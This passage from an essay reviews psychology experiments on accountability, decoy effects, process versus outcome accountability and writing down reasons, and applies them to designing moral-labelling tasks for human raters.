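| With contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With further supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant details moved unaccountable people's predictions about 0.26 grade points toward the average, and accountable people's about 0.51. Learning that the hard-working Robert was cheerful and played tennis lowered accountable participants' predictions of his grade from about 3.6 to about 3.1. Predictions about David followed the same pattern, and the difference between accountable and unaccountable people was statistically significant for both Robert and David.

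Accountable people were also worse at telling useful from useless information about Robert. They moved 0.55 points in response to facts that contradicted the original evidence, hardly more than they moved for irrelevant details. Unaccountable people moved 0.40 points for contradictory facts and 0.26 for irrelevant ones.

Accountable people were willing to make bold predictions when they thought the evidence justified them. Mere caution would have moved their predictions toward the average whatever they knew. When they had only relevant facts, their predictions were as far from the average as those of unaccountable people, or slightly further. When they received additional supporting facts, their predictions became more extreme than those of unaccountable people, and in David's case this difference was significant on its own.

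Their notes show how they used the irrelevant details. One participant thought Robert's never having dated anyone for longer than two months was a sign of emotional instability, which would harm his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial, and a third thought that playing sports showed energy and would help him. Among participants who received irrelevant details, the notes of accountable participants had an average integrative complexity of 2.10, compared with 1.50 for unaccountable ones. Among those who received only relevant facts, the averages were 1.35 and 1.40. Adjusting for complexity weakened the relationship between accountability and moderate predictions but did not remove it, so complex thinking probably explains only part of the effect.

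Tetlock and Boettger themselves doubted whether dilution is always an error. People rarely mention irrelevant details in conversation, so a listener can reasonably assume that a detail matters. Accountable participants also had a good reason to find a use for every detail, because they expected an interview about which types of information people use in forming impressions. An interview about which facts to ignore might have had the opposite effect.

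Auditors offer a harder test, since part of their job is to pick out the few figures that matter in a large file. In 1997, Glover studied auditors under both accountability and time pressure, which is relevant to raters paid by the item. The same year, Hoffman and Patton examined dilution in auditors' fraud judgments and whether accountability makes auditors more conservative. The distinction matters because an auditor who suspects fraud too readily needs a different remedy from one who is distracted by irrelevant details.

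### Answers that are easier to defend

Accountability can also push people toward an option because it is easy to justify. Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. If an agent adds a third flat that is also nearby but smaller and even more expensive, the second flat becomes more attractive because it is clearly better than the third. This is called the attraction effect, or decoy effect. Simonson found in 1989 that it grew stronger when people had to justify their choice to others.

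The decoy effect occurs when adding a third, inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it. In a 2006 study, Slaughter, Bagger and Li found the effect only among people who expected to be accountable. In an experiment with 242 participants, Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013) confirmed that accountability to others does not reduce the effect and may increase it. Making people think about how much they might regret the choice did reduce it. Connolly and his colleagues suggest that "it beats the third one" is a weak reason that may satisfy an audience but is less likely to satisfy people who imagine regretting the decision themselves.

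By the same reasoning, accountability should strengthen the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes. A middle option is easy to defend against critics on either side. This may be another reason evasive raters pick the middle of a moral scale.

People who have invested in a failing project face a similar temptation, because abandoning it means admitting a mistake. The money is a sunk cost, gone whatever they do, so only future costs and benefits should matter. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1992 study by Simonson and Staw as evidence that accountability can make people more defensive and more committed to such projects. A rater who has given the same verdict on twenty similar items and now has doubts may feel some of the same pressure, because a different verdict would call the first twenty into question.

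Tetlock and Mellers also list studies in which accountability made people avoid risks, avoid options with unknown risks, and fall for plausible but wrong arguments. Hall and colleagues add increased age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations to these harms. The benefits Tetlock and Mellers list include greater attention to evidence against one's own hypothesis and a better grasp of how one thing varies with another.

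### When does accountability help?

Most of these results fit a simple rule. Accountability reduces an error when people know how to avoid it but don't think enough to do so. It increases an error when the wrong answer is easier to defend than the right one, or when the extra information people consider is misleading.

Jurors know that the order of the evidence should not matter, and participants in the essay experiments know that people can argue for things they do not believe. They only need to remember this at the right moment, and expecting to explain themselves gives them a reason to. In Robert's case, by contrast, participants had one useful fact, and extra effort could only lead them to useless ones. In the decoy experiments, the irrelevant option gave people an argument they would otherwise have lacked.

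The rule also implies that accountability will sometimes have no effect. Someone who has never learned that small samples vary more than large ones is unlikely to discover it just because they expect an interview. Lerner and Tetlock asked in their 1999 review when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or increases it. Lerner (2003) proposes several factors for predicting which will happen.

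It is harder to say whether the rule can predict results, because it is easy to fit to results that are already known. Gordon, Rozelle and Baxter found in 1989 that accountability increased age stereotyping, which one can explain by saying that an applicant's age was an easy reason to give. If accountability had reduced stereotyping, one could have said that stereotypes come from lazy thinking. To avoid this, researchers would have to classify the error beforehand. They could ask one group of people which answer is easier to defend, then test on another group whether accountability makes that answer more common. They could also offer money for accuracy to people who are not held accountable. If the money reduces the error, people evidently knew the better method and were not using it.

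The essay experiment by Corneille and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They varied how relevant the essay looked and predicted that accountability would matter only when it looked irrelevant. The result seems to conflict with the dilution experiment, in which accountable people made more use of irrelevant information. A footnote by Tetlock and Boettger suggests a way to reconcile the two. They expect dilution to disappear if the details are so remote that nobody could connect them with the question, such as methane storms on Jupiter in a description of Robert. People can more easily invent a connection between cheerfulness and grades than between an author's metaphors and their opinion of euthanasia. Accountable people therefore seem to reject information when they cannot explain its relevance, and to use it when they can, even if the explanation is wrong.

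For raters, this would mean that requiring a justification removes considerations they cannot put into words and adds some that merely sound good. Removing the unexplained considerations could hurt as well as help, because a rater's uneasiness about a scenario may be a prejudice or a response to something important that the rater cannot yet explain.

### How far can the experiments be trusted?

The main review of this research, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, concludes that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, but also recognises negative ones. Drawing on the review, Schillemans reports that experiments most often found that people took longer to decide, which indicates effort but not necessarily a better decision. Schillemans also reports that about 83% of the research took place in laboratories,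 73% used student samples, and effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals.

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) searched for published articles, books and conference papers, according to the supplement to their review. Experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. The literature therefore probably makes the effects of accountability look larger and more reliable than they are, and counting the experiments that found an effect cannot correct for this.

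Many of the classic experiments were also small. The dilution result depends on a comparison among four groups of 20 people. In Robert's case, accountability increased dilution by about one standard deviation, a very large effect for psychology. Even if the true effect is that large, an exact replication with the same number of people would produce a significant result only about six times in ten. If it is half as large, most replications would not find a significant result. The predictions about David lend some support, but the same 160 people made them, so they are not an independent replication.

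Small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects, because a modest difference would not have been significant. Estimates from the three self-grading experiments vary widely. Accountable and unaccountable students differed by about 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment, which was at the edge of statistical significance, and by about 2.1 in the second. In the third, identifiable and unaccountable students differed by about 0.6. All three differences point in the same direction, so accountability probably makes people grade themselves more strictly, but the size of the effect is unknown.

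Schillemans tried to reproduce the murder-trial experiment under more realistic conditions. His participants judged whether the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation was guilty of mismanagement, using nine pieces of evidence for guilt and nine against. He first tested 86 students and 77 professional regulators, then used a stronger form of accountability with 85 judges and other legal professionals.

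In the first two groups, accountability had no measurable effect. Participants sometimes missed or disregarded the sentence that told them about it, and raters may do the same with such a sentence in an annotation guideline. The last evidence participants read influenced their verdicts most, the reverse of the order effect in the 1983 experiment. Schillemans attributes this to the lack of a pause between reading and judging. The professionals were at least as susceptible to this order effect as the students, although they made half as many mistakes in recalling the evidence.

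For the legal professionals, Schillemans replaced the written notice with the prospect of explaining their judgment face to face to colleagues and professors. Accountable participants recalled more of the evidence correctly (p = 0.008) and made fewer mistakes (p = 0.027). If the two groups were about equal in size, these differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. Accountability did not make participants significantly more likely to weigh the evidence in connected prose instead of listing points. According to the abstract, accountability also removed the bias toward recent evidence, but the results section reports no test of this. The study supports the claim that accountability makes people read more carefully, but does not show whether it corrects the error that the original experiment studied.

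Tetlock and his colleagues attributed the early findings, both the benefits of accountability and the dilution effect, partly to more complex thinking. Ploger found no significant effect of accountability on complexity, which casts some doubt on that explanation. Ploger's result does not overturn the findings about errors, since people could attend more closely to evidence without writing more complex notes about it.

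The finding that timing matters is better supported than most of the others because it appeared in two quite different tasks, the murder trial and the personality predictions, though both experiments came from Tetlock's laboratory. Accountability plausibly increases dilution, and the experiment that found this was carefully designed, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

### Adding irrelevant details to the nurse item

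Suppose a project makes the item about the nurse more lifelike by adding a sentence just before the question:

> The nurse moved to the city two years ago, plays tennis at weekends and is known for being cheerful.

The dilution effect may extend to moral labels, though this is an inference. If it does, the new sentence will influence raters who must justify their answers more than raters who don't. One might write that a cheerful person would want to spare the family. Another might suggest that a newcomer to the city does not yet know how families there expect to hear bad news. Raters who would have called the lie clearly wrong, or clearly acceptable, would move toward the middle of the scale. Their rationales would be longer and mention more considerations, which a reviewer could easily mistake for careful work.

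Moral judgments differ from predictions in ways that could weaken the effect. Participants who felt unsure about Robert could fall back on an average grade, but raters judging a nurse have no average verdict to use. If the form offers only "wrong" and "acceptable", a small shift will change the label only for raters who were nearly undecided. It is also harder to establish that a detail is irrelevant to a moral judgment. Most people would ignore the tennis, but if the nurse had just worked a fourteen-hour shift, some would consider this an excuse and others would not. A project could copy Tetlock and Boettger's procedure and have a separate group rate each detail, but the group's agreement to ignore a detail would not show that raters should ignore it.

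Accountability might be useful if the item were changed in other ways. If a senior doctor had ordered the nurse to reassure the family, a hasty rater might overlook the order and condemn the nurse's character, an error that resembles overattribution. A rater who knew before reading that they would have to justify their rating might give the order more weight. Such a rater might also give more weight to the patient's wishes if a long item mentioned near the end that he had begged the nurse not to tell his family about the pain.

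A harder problem is that raters might choose a verdict because it is easier to justify in writing, even when they don't know the reviewer's opinion. "Nurses should not lie" fits on one line, while a defence of a nurse's lie takes several sentences and may sound callous. If raters chose the verdict with the shorter defence, they would agree with one another more often without having changed their minds about honesty or kindness.

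A project could test for dilution by giving raters the item with or without the irrelevant sentence, and with or without a required justification. If justification increases dilution, adding the sentence should shift the average label more among raters who must give reasons than among those who don't. The test would need far more people than the original experiment, with about 125 raters in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two shifts. Removing irrelevant details from items before asking anyone to explain a label would be cheaper, but developers may learn less from stripped-down scenarios about how people judge messy real situations.

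## Should raters answer for their reasoning or for their results?

In most of these experiments, participants expected to explain how they had reached a judgment, which is process accountability. Annotation projects often add outcome accountability by checking labels against an answer key or other raters' labels. The two demands can conflict because a label that matches the key is not always the more carefully reasoned one.

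### The case for each

Tetlock and Mellers compare judging intelligence analysts by their reasoning with judging them by the accuracy of their political forecasts. An analyst can reason well and still be wrong because of something nobody could have foreseen. If the agency punishes wrong forecasts, analysts may protect themselves by predicting whatever their colleagues predict, or may raise their scores by answering more easy questions. Similarly, when managers' bonuses at the food company Heinz depended on rising earnings, they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance.

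Process accountability also has weaknesses. Analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous, and official guidelines may discourage a better method that nobody has thought to include.

Process accountability mostly does better than outcome accountability in laboratory experiments, according to a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. In 1996, for example, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who answered for their reasoning had more realistic confidence in their judgments. They argued that outcome accountability puts pressure on people without showing them how to improve. But process accountability did not make people's judgments more accurate overall in that study, and it led them to use irrelevant information more often.

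Holding people accountable for results can even make them abandon good advice. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants looked at three of a student's grades and guessed whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers told them that guessing "honours" for anyone with at least two A's would be right 70% of the time. Participants whose evaluation and pay depended on accuracy followed this rule less often and did worse, presumably because they hoped to beat 70%.

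Patil and colleagues doubt that such experiments compare the two kinds of accountability fairly. People who answered for their reasoning usually did not know what the evaluator considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare a defence that would satisfy anyone. People who answered for results often knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a statistical model or with experts' judgments. The first group also typically expected an interview, which may have made them feel the researchers valued their views, while some of the second group were offered only a bonus. An employer with strict rules about how to reason might not get the benefits seen in the laboratory.

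### Judgments that are hard to explain

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that the benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. Their participants predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly people, and learned the right answer after each prediction. In the first experiment, 131 students made 120 predictions each. Some expected to justify their method in an interview, while others expected to be evaluated only on accuracy.

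The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. For half of the students, each feature added a fixed number of points, apart from some random variation:

popularity = 1 + 3 × (first feature) + 2 × (second feature) + 1 × (third feature)

Each feature was coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so a phone with all three scored 7 and a phone with only the first scored 4. For the other students, the researchers transformed these scores so that phones with middling scores became the most popular and no feature was good or bad by itself. The phone with all three features now scored 1, and the phone with only the first scored 7.

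Students who had to answer for their method made more accurate predictions when the effects of the features added up, but not when the effect of one feature depended on the others. A second experiment with 87 students had the same result. In the additive version, the average error was 2.46 points for students who answered for their method and 2.73 for those who answered for accuracy. The improvement came from students who did poorly on a test of analytical reasoning.

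De Langhe and colleagues explain that people who expect to justify their method look for rules they can state, such as "red phones are more popular". Such rules are useless when red is an advantage only on some phones. Remembering similar phones and how popular they were works better in that case, but having to justify one's method does not improve this kind of memory.

Moral judgments may resemble the harder version, though this is an inference. If the family could have asked for better pain relief had the nurse told them the truth, many people would judge the lie much more harshly, and the comfort it gave might count for little. If nothing more could have been done for the patient, the same comfort might be a good reason for the lie. A rater who must justify a label might settle for a simple rule about lying and miss how these facts interact.

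Everyone in these experiments was held accountable, so the experiments cannot show whether explaining one's method improved judgment or answering for results damaged it. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) included a group that did not have to justify anything. Participants learned to use the legs, antennae, wings and spots of imaginary bugs to estimate how poisonous the bugs were. After 20 randomly chosen judgments out of 250 in practice, some participants had to write a justification clear enough for another person to make the same estimate.

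Writing justifications did not improve accuracy for either the 144 people whose task involved interacting features or the 110 whose task had features that simply added up. People were slightly less confident immediately after writing one. The quality of their reasons was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with correlations of −0.03 and 0.16. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may have worsened people's judgments in the earlier studies, rather than process accountability improving them. But they paid all their participants for accuracy, so the experiments mainly tested adding justifications to a task in which results already mattered. Raters who must justify every label might also react differently from people who justify one judgment in twelve.

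### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The largest experiment on this question favoured outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people who forecast political events from August 2014 to June 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Forecasters worked alone or in teams. They gave probabilities, could write justifications, and could update their forecasts until a question closed.

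Everyone in the main experiment took a 90-minute forecasting course that taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group answered only for accuracy, and the second only for the quality of their reasoning and effort. The third had hybrid accountability, which means they answered for both, and each counted for half of their score.

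The score for reasoning and effort had two equal parts. One part measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their justifications. For the other part, trained forecasters outside the competition rated each justification from 1 to 5 on how useful it was and how well it applied the course. They could not see who had written it or what probability the writer had given. An average of 10.8 people rated each justification. Forecasters received monthly feedback with examples of good justifications.

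The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. The outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the other as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that North Korea will test a missile, and therefore a 25% chance that it won't. If North Korea tests one, the score is:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

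If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it does not happen, the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2, while answering 50% always scores 0.5. Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If they think the chance of an event is *p* but report *q*, their expected score is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

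Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They also measured how often people who read a group's justifications changed their own forecasts:

| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of group average (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning and effort | 0.330 | 10.6% |

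The group that answered only for reasoning and effort was significantly less accurate than either of the others. On a question with two possible outcomes, a score of 0.277 corresponds to giving a 63% probability to the outcome that occurred, and 0.330 corresponds to giving it 59%. Among individual forecasters, the difference was smaller, and it was statistically significant by the Brier score but not by a second measure of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, and those who answered for accuracy did better on later ones. The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first and outcome accountability to help later.

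Feedback may explain part of this. People who answered for accuracy received a Brier score whenever a question closed. Those who answered for reasoning learned the outcomes but did not receive their Brier scores until the end of the season. They also dropped out more often. Among people working alone, 22% of those who answered for reasoning left, compared with 14% of those who answered for accuracy.

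In all three groups, people who said they used the guidelines more often made better forecasts, so the guidelines themselves do not seem to have been the problem. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate, perhaps because some of its members applied them to earn points rather than to improve a forecast. The researchers excluded comments that contained only text from a drop-down menu, and one person had submitted about 60% of them.

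Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters with no accountability did much worse than those held accountable for accuracy (0.411 against 0.282). This comparison is less trustworthy because the unaccountable forecasters used a separate website, joined through press coverage of the tournament, met fewer entry requirements, and received neither training nor feedback. Chang and colleagues first describe randomly assigning forecasters on that website to an unaccountable or an accountable group, but later say that assignment to the unaccountable group was not random.

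The researchers checked whether training explained the difference by comparing trained and untrained people who were accountable for accuracy. Their scores, 0.277 and 0.269, did not differ significantly, so the lack of training probably did not cause the unaccountable group's poor result. Feedback or the recruitment of different people could still have contributed.

Process accountability did produce more helpful justifications. Readers changed their forecasts more often after reading them. A thousand readings would lead to about 106 changed forecasts if the writers answered for their reasoning, and 82 if they answered for accuracy. Across all three groups, 85% of the changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement per change was about the same for each group. If this carries over to annotation, a project that wants rationales other people can learn from might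 reward good reasoning even if doing so does not improve the labels.

### Rating people's work

Rating employees is closer to moral labelling, because it also involves judging someone's conduct. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students acted as managers and rated four subordinates after watching videos of them. The researchers knew how well each subordinate had performed because they had chosen how many scenes of good and bad work to show. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing were more accurate.

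This is direct evidence that a written justification can improve ratings. But in another condition, the researchers told students that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low, and students who had to justify their ratings then rated the subordinates more favourably than those who did not. Requiring a justification therefore made students more responsive to a hint about what the ratings should be, as well as more accurate.

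The person being rated can also influence the rating. Research going back to Klimoski and Inks (1990), *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, has found that managers' ratings move toward employees' self-ratings. In *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), 261 students rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work after seeing the subordinate's self-rating, which influenced their ratings of poor work but not of good work. *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) found that students also rated poor work more leniently when they expected to give the subordinate feedback. Ratings were highest when they expected to give feedback and had seen a self-rating. Neither the expectation of giving feedback nor the self-rating made a significant difference when the work was good, perhaps because honest praise is easy to give.

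Raters of moral scenarios do not have to face the nurse, so they have less reason to be lenient. They might still soften a label if they expect the person who wrote the item, or someone who has told a similar lie, to read their reasons.

Harari and Rudolph's (2017) meta-analysis, *The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings*, combines the results of many studies on this subject. A change in how generous ratings are is weak evidence that they have become more accurate. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of 10 studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and supposed signs of bad rating, such as leniency.

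### Who wrote the answer key?

Forecasters who answer for accuracy eventually learn whether they were right, because an event such as a North Korean missile test either happens or doesn't, regardless of what the person who wrote the question believes. No later event will show whether the nurse should have lied, so a project that holds raters accountable for results must compare their labels with someone's opinion, such as a researcher's, an ethics panel's or the majority's.

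An answer key makes raters accountable to its author. Each time the website marks "acceptable" as an error, raters learn more about the author's views, and they have a financial reason to conform to them. Patil and colleagues observe that in many experiments on outcome accountability, people also knew the standard the researchers would judge them by. None of these studies tested answer keys for moral labels, so applying their results here is an inference.

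Even a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts would not solve this problem. If a project asks for probabilities and uses the Brier score, where lower is better, a rater may consider the lie acceptable but be 80% sure that the key says "wrong". The rater does best by reporting 80% for "wrong", with an expected score of 0.32. Reporting 10%, in line with the rater's own moral view, would give an expected score of 1.30. The rule elicits an honest prediction of the key, which is useful only if the project wants to know what the key's author thinks.

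An experiment on performance ratings shows how an authority's opinion can mislead people even when there is a correct answer. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on their justifications, and some expected a reward for ratings close to the interviewer's true performance scores. Half of the participants also learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Accountable participants who knew the supervisor's view gave lower ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. They may have treated the supervisor's opinion as a clue to the right answer. Raters paid for matching an answer key have even more reason to look to its author's opinion, because that opinion determines which answers earn them money.

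Raters are sometimes supposed to learn the views of whoever wrote the answer key. If a company hires raters to apply its policy on hateful posts, learning how the company interprets that policy is part of the job. The key becomes a problem when the labels are presented as the raters' own moral judgments, because agreement with the key may only show that the raters have learned its author's views.

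Answer keys are still useful for catching careless work. Consider a much easier item:

> A nurse steals a dying patient's painkillers and sells them. Is what the nurse did acceptable?

A rater who answers "acceptable" when an item describes plainly wrong conduct has probably misread the question or not read it at all. One such answer could be a slip, so a project can mix ten clear items into the job and require nine correct answers. Someone who picks one of two labels at random has about a 1% chance of passing, while a careful rater who gets each clear item right 98% of the time has a 98% chance. Some of the items must describe plainly acceptable conduct, or a rater could pass by always clicking "wrong".

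This check would probably miss a rater who pastes in a chatbot's verdicts, since language models do well on items that most people agree about. Whoever wrote the key may also think an item is clear only because everyone in the office shares the same view. To avoid this, the project could first give the items to a separate, varied group and keep only the items on which nearly everyone agrees. A rater might also fail the check because of an unusual but sincere moral view, which a written justification could reveal.

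On disputed items such as the nurse's lie, the project could score the reasoning instead of the label. Reviewers might check whether the rater noticed that the patient had been in pain and considered what the family would have wanted to know. But raters can also learn from these scores which verdict the reviewers prefer. In the forecasting tournament, reviewers could judge a justification without seeing the writer's probability. Hiding the label would help less here, because a justification such as "He lied to people who trusted him" reveals the verdict.

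If the project shows raters examples of good rationales, it should include a strong one for each verdict. It should also check whether reviewers give similar scores to rationales that condemn the lie and rationales that excuse it.

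## Does writing down reasons change a judgment, and do the reasons explain it?

A project that scores its raters' reasoning assumes that a rationale shows how the rater reached the label. Suppose a rater calls the nurse's lie wrong and writes that the family could have asked for better pain relief. The rater could write the same words whether that thought led to the judgment or came only later, when the rater had to explain an immediate feeling that the lie was wrong. In the second case, the reason defends the judgment but did not cause it.

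Writing down reasons might change a rater's judgment even if nobody will read them. While looking for reasons, the rater could find a new argument and change the label because of it. The rater could also leave every label unchanged and write explanations that have little to do with how the rater chose them.

### Jams, courses and posters

In most accountability experiments people expect an audience, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of analysing reasons. Timothy Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, studied people who analysed their reasons more or less privately. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each of five jams before rating them, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their university major.

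The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks discuss the results in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The correlation with the experts' ranking of the five jams was 0.55 among students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11, close to no relationship, among those who had. A student who swaps the experts' first and third choices, and also their fourth and fifth, has a correlation of 0.5. One who puts the experts' second choice last and their last choice third can have a correlation of 0.1.

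In a second study, 243 students chose among psychology courses, and the "experts" were students who had already taken them. Some participants wrote reasons for or against each course, while others rated how every piece of information affected their decision. Wilson and Schooler report that both exercises made people's choices correspond less with expert opinion. But AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the article, reports that writing reasons made students less likely to register for the better courses without significantly changing how much they favoured them. The effect on registration was also weaker than that of rating every detail. Wilson and Schooler think that rating every detail makes the options look more alike, which resembles the dilution effect.

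People who disagree with an expert about jam have hardly made a mistake if they enjoy the jam they choose, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, checked whether people were still happy with a choice weeks later. They showed 43 women students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, including a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. They were told they would not have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter put the pages in a bin. The other students wrote about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters anonymously and picked one to take home while alone in the room.

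| | Did not write reasons | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The satisfaction score combines students' telephone answers to five questions, such as whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it. Zero is the average across all students. The difference between students who had written reasons and those who had not was statistically significant, at roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Both groups liked their chosen posters equally when they made their choice, so the dissatisfaction developed later.

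### Why looking for reasons can change a preference

Wilson and colleagues explain that people often don't know exactly why they like something. When they have to say why, they mention whatever comes to mind easily and sounds plausible. Someone who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject, and then like the painting less as a result. Weeks later they have stopped thinking about reasons, and their original liking returns.

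The students' notes fit this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For each art poster the averages were 1.59 and 1.20, a difference that was not significant, even though students who had written no reasons overwhelmingly preferred the art. The attitude implied by a student's reasons also closely matched her later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93. The reasons seem to have led students to judgments they would not otherwise have made.

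Newell and Shanks give less weight to a similar match in the jam study, because students may have wanted their ratings to agree with what they had just written. This seems less likely with the posters, because the ratings were anonymous and the notes had been thrown away, but people can want to be consistent for their own sake. Newell and Shanks also point out that most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have written about the features that were easiest to remember. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

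The effect also seems to depend on how much people know about the subject. Among students who had taken few art courses, satisfaction averaged 0.21 for those who gave no reasons and −0.54 for those who did. Among students who had taken more, the averages were 0.14 and −0.02. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, but an earlier experiment on political attitudes had found the same pattern. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people hold more consistent beliefs, so the first reason they think of will probably support the view they already had.

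The effect of writing down reasons also depends on whether people can put the judgment into words. Wilson and colleagues expect no harm from analysing one's reasons for liking a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons and most are probably the real ones. In a 2000 study by McMackin and Slovic, writing reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon.

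These findings don't support the broader idea that people decide better when they don't think. Newell and Shanks describe a well-known experiment in which people chose the best of several fictional cars more often after solving anagrams than after thinking about the cars. Many researchers could not reproduce the result, and in a later experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whether they had thought about it or not. Those experiments varied how long people thought, not whether they wrote reasons, so they don't contradict the poster result, though that result comes from only 43 students at one university.

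Any application to moral labels is an inference, and it is unclear whether judging the nurse is more like liking a poster or estimating the length of a river. Working out what the family could have done with the truth resembles the river task, while sensing whether the nurse was being kind or patronising is closer to liking a poster. If writing reasons shifts labels only temporarily, raters who wrote reasons should return to their earlier view when retested a few weeks later without a justification box. The project would then have to decide which label to keep, without a satisfaction score to help it choose.

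### Judges who wrote their reasons first

Lawyers have long believed that writing an opinion restrains a judge's impulses. Some judges report changing a ruling they had in mind because it "won't write", meaning that they cannot justify it on paper. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested this belief with serving Chinese judges. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), contains an earlier version of the research with detailed results for 145 judges.

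In the main case, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them, hit the motorcycle, and one of them died. The judges decided whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter, and what sentence she should receive. Half of them also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, which another court would deal with separately. The bribe had no legal bearing on the question of self-defence. Some judges decided straight away, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait at least a minute. The average sentences, in years, were:

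| Before deciding, judges | Without the bribe | With the bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing further | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Wrote their reasons | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Waited at least a minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In the published article, Liu concludes that judges who wrote reasons first were significantly less affected by the irrelevant information. The figures in the thesis are less decisive. Writing reduced the effect of the bribe by 0.96 years, but this was significant only at the 10% level. Waiting produced a similar reduction, which just missed that level. The verdicts show no clear pattern either. Knowing about the bribe raised the conviction rate by about 15 percentage points among judges who decided straight away and about 14 among those who waited, but lowered it by 3 points among those who wrote reasons. None of these differences was significant.

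If the benefit is real, writing may not have caused it, since a compulsory pause did about as well. Judges who wrote reasons took 322 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who decided straight away took 206. For a labelling project, a delayed "submit" button would then be a serious alternative to a justification box.

In a second case, a man stole from his co-workers, and half of the judges learned that he had recently been in prison for theft, which calls for a longer sentence under Chinese law. This information added about a year to the sentence whether or not judges wrote reasons first, so writing did not simply make them more lenient or more cautious about everything. Judges who wrote reasons apparently set aside the fact they were legally required to ignore in the first case, but still used the recent imprisonment, which they were legally required to consider.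 Participants in the dilution experiments had no such rule, and they used irrelevant details.

In another experiment in the published article, judges delegated the writing of reasons, as some do to their clerks, and this reinforced their biases. A rater who chooses a label and has a chatbot write the rationale is in a similar position, though Liu did not study raters.

Another experiment in the thesis tested the timing of writing by having every judge write reasons, either before or after ruling. In the case, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured someone, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Fourteen of the 44 judges who ruled first ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote first. Those who wrote first were also less confident in their rulings (56% against 69%). In a different experiment, Liu told some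 judges that law students would discuss their anonymous decisions, and this made no detectable difference. Writing therefore seems to have mattered more than a rather remote audience, although the two experiments used different cases.

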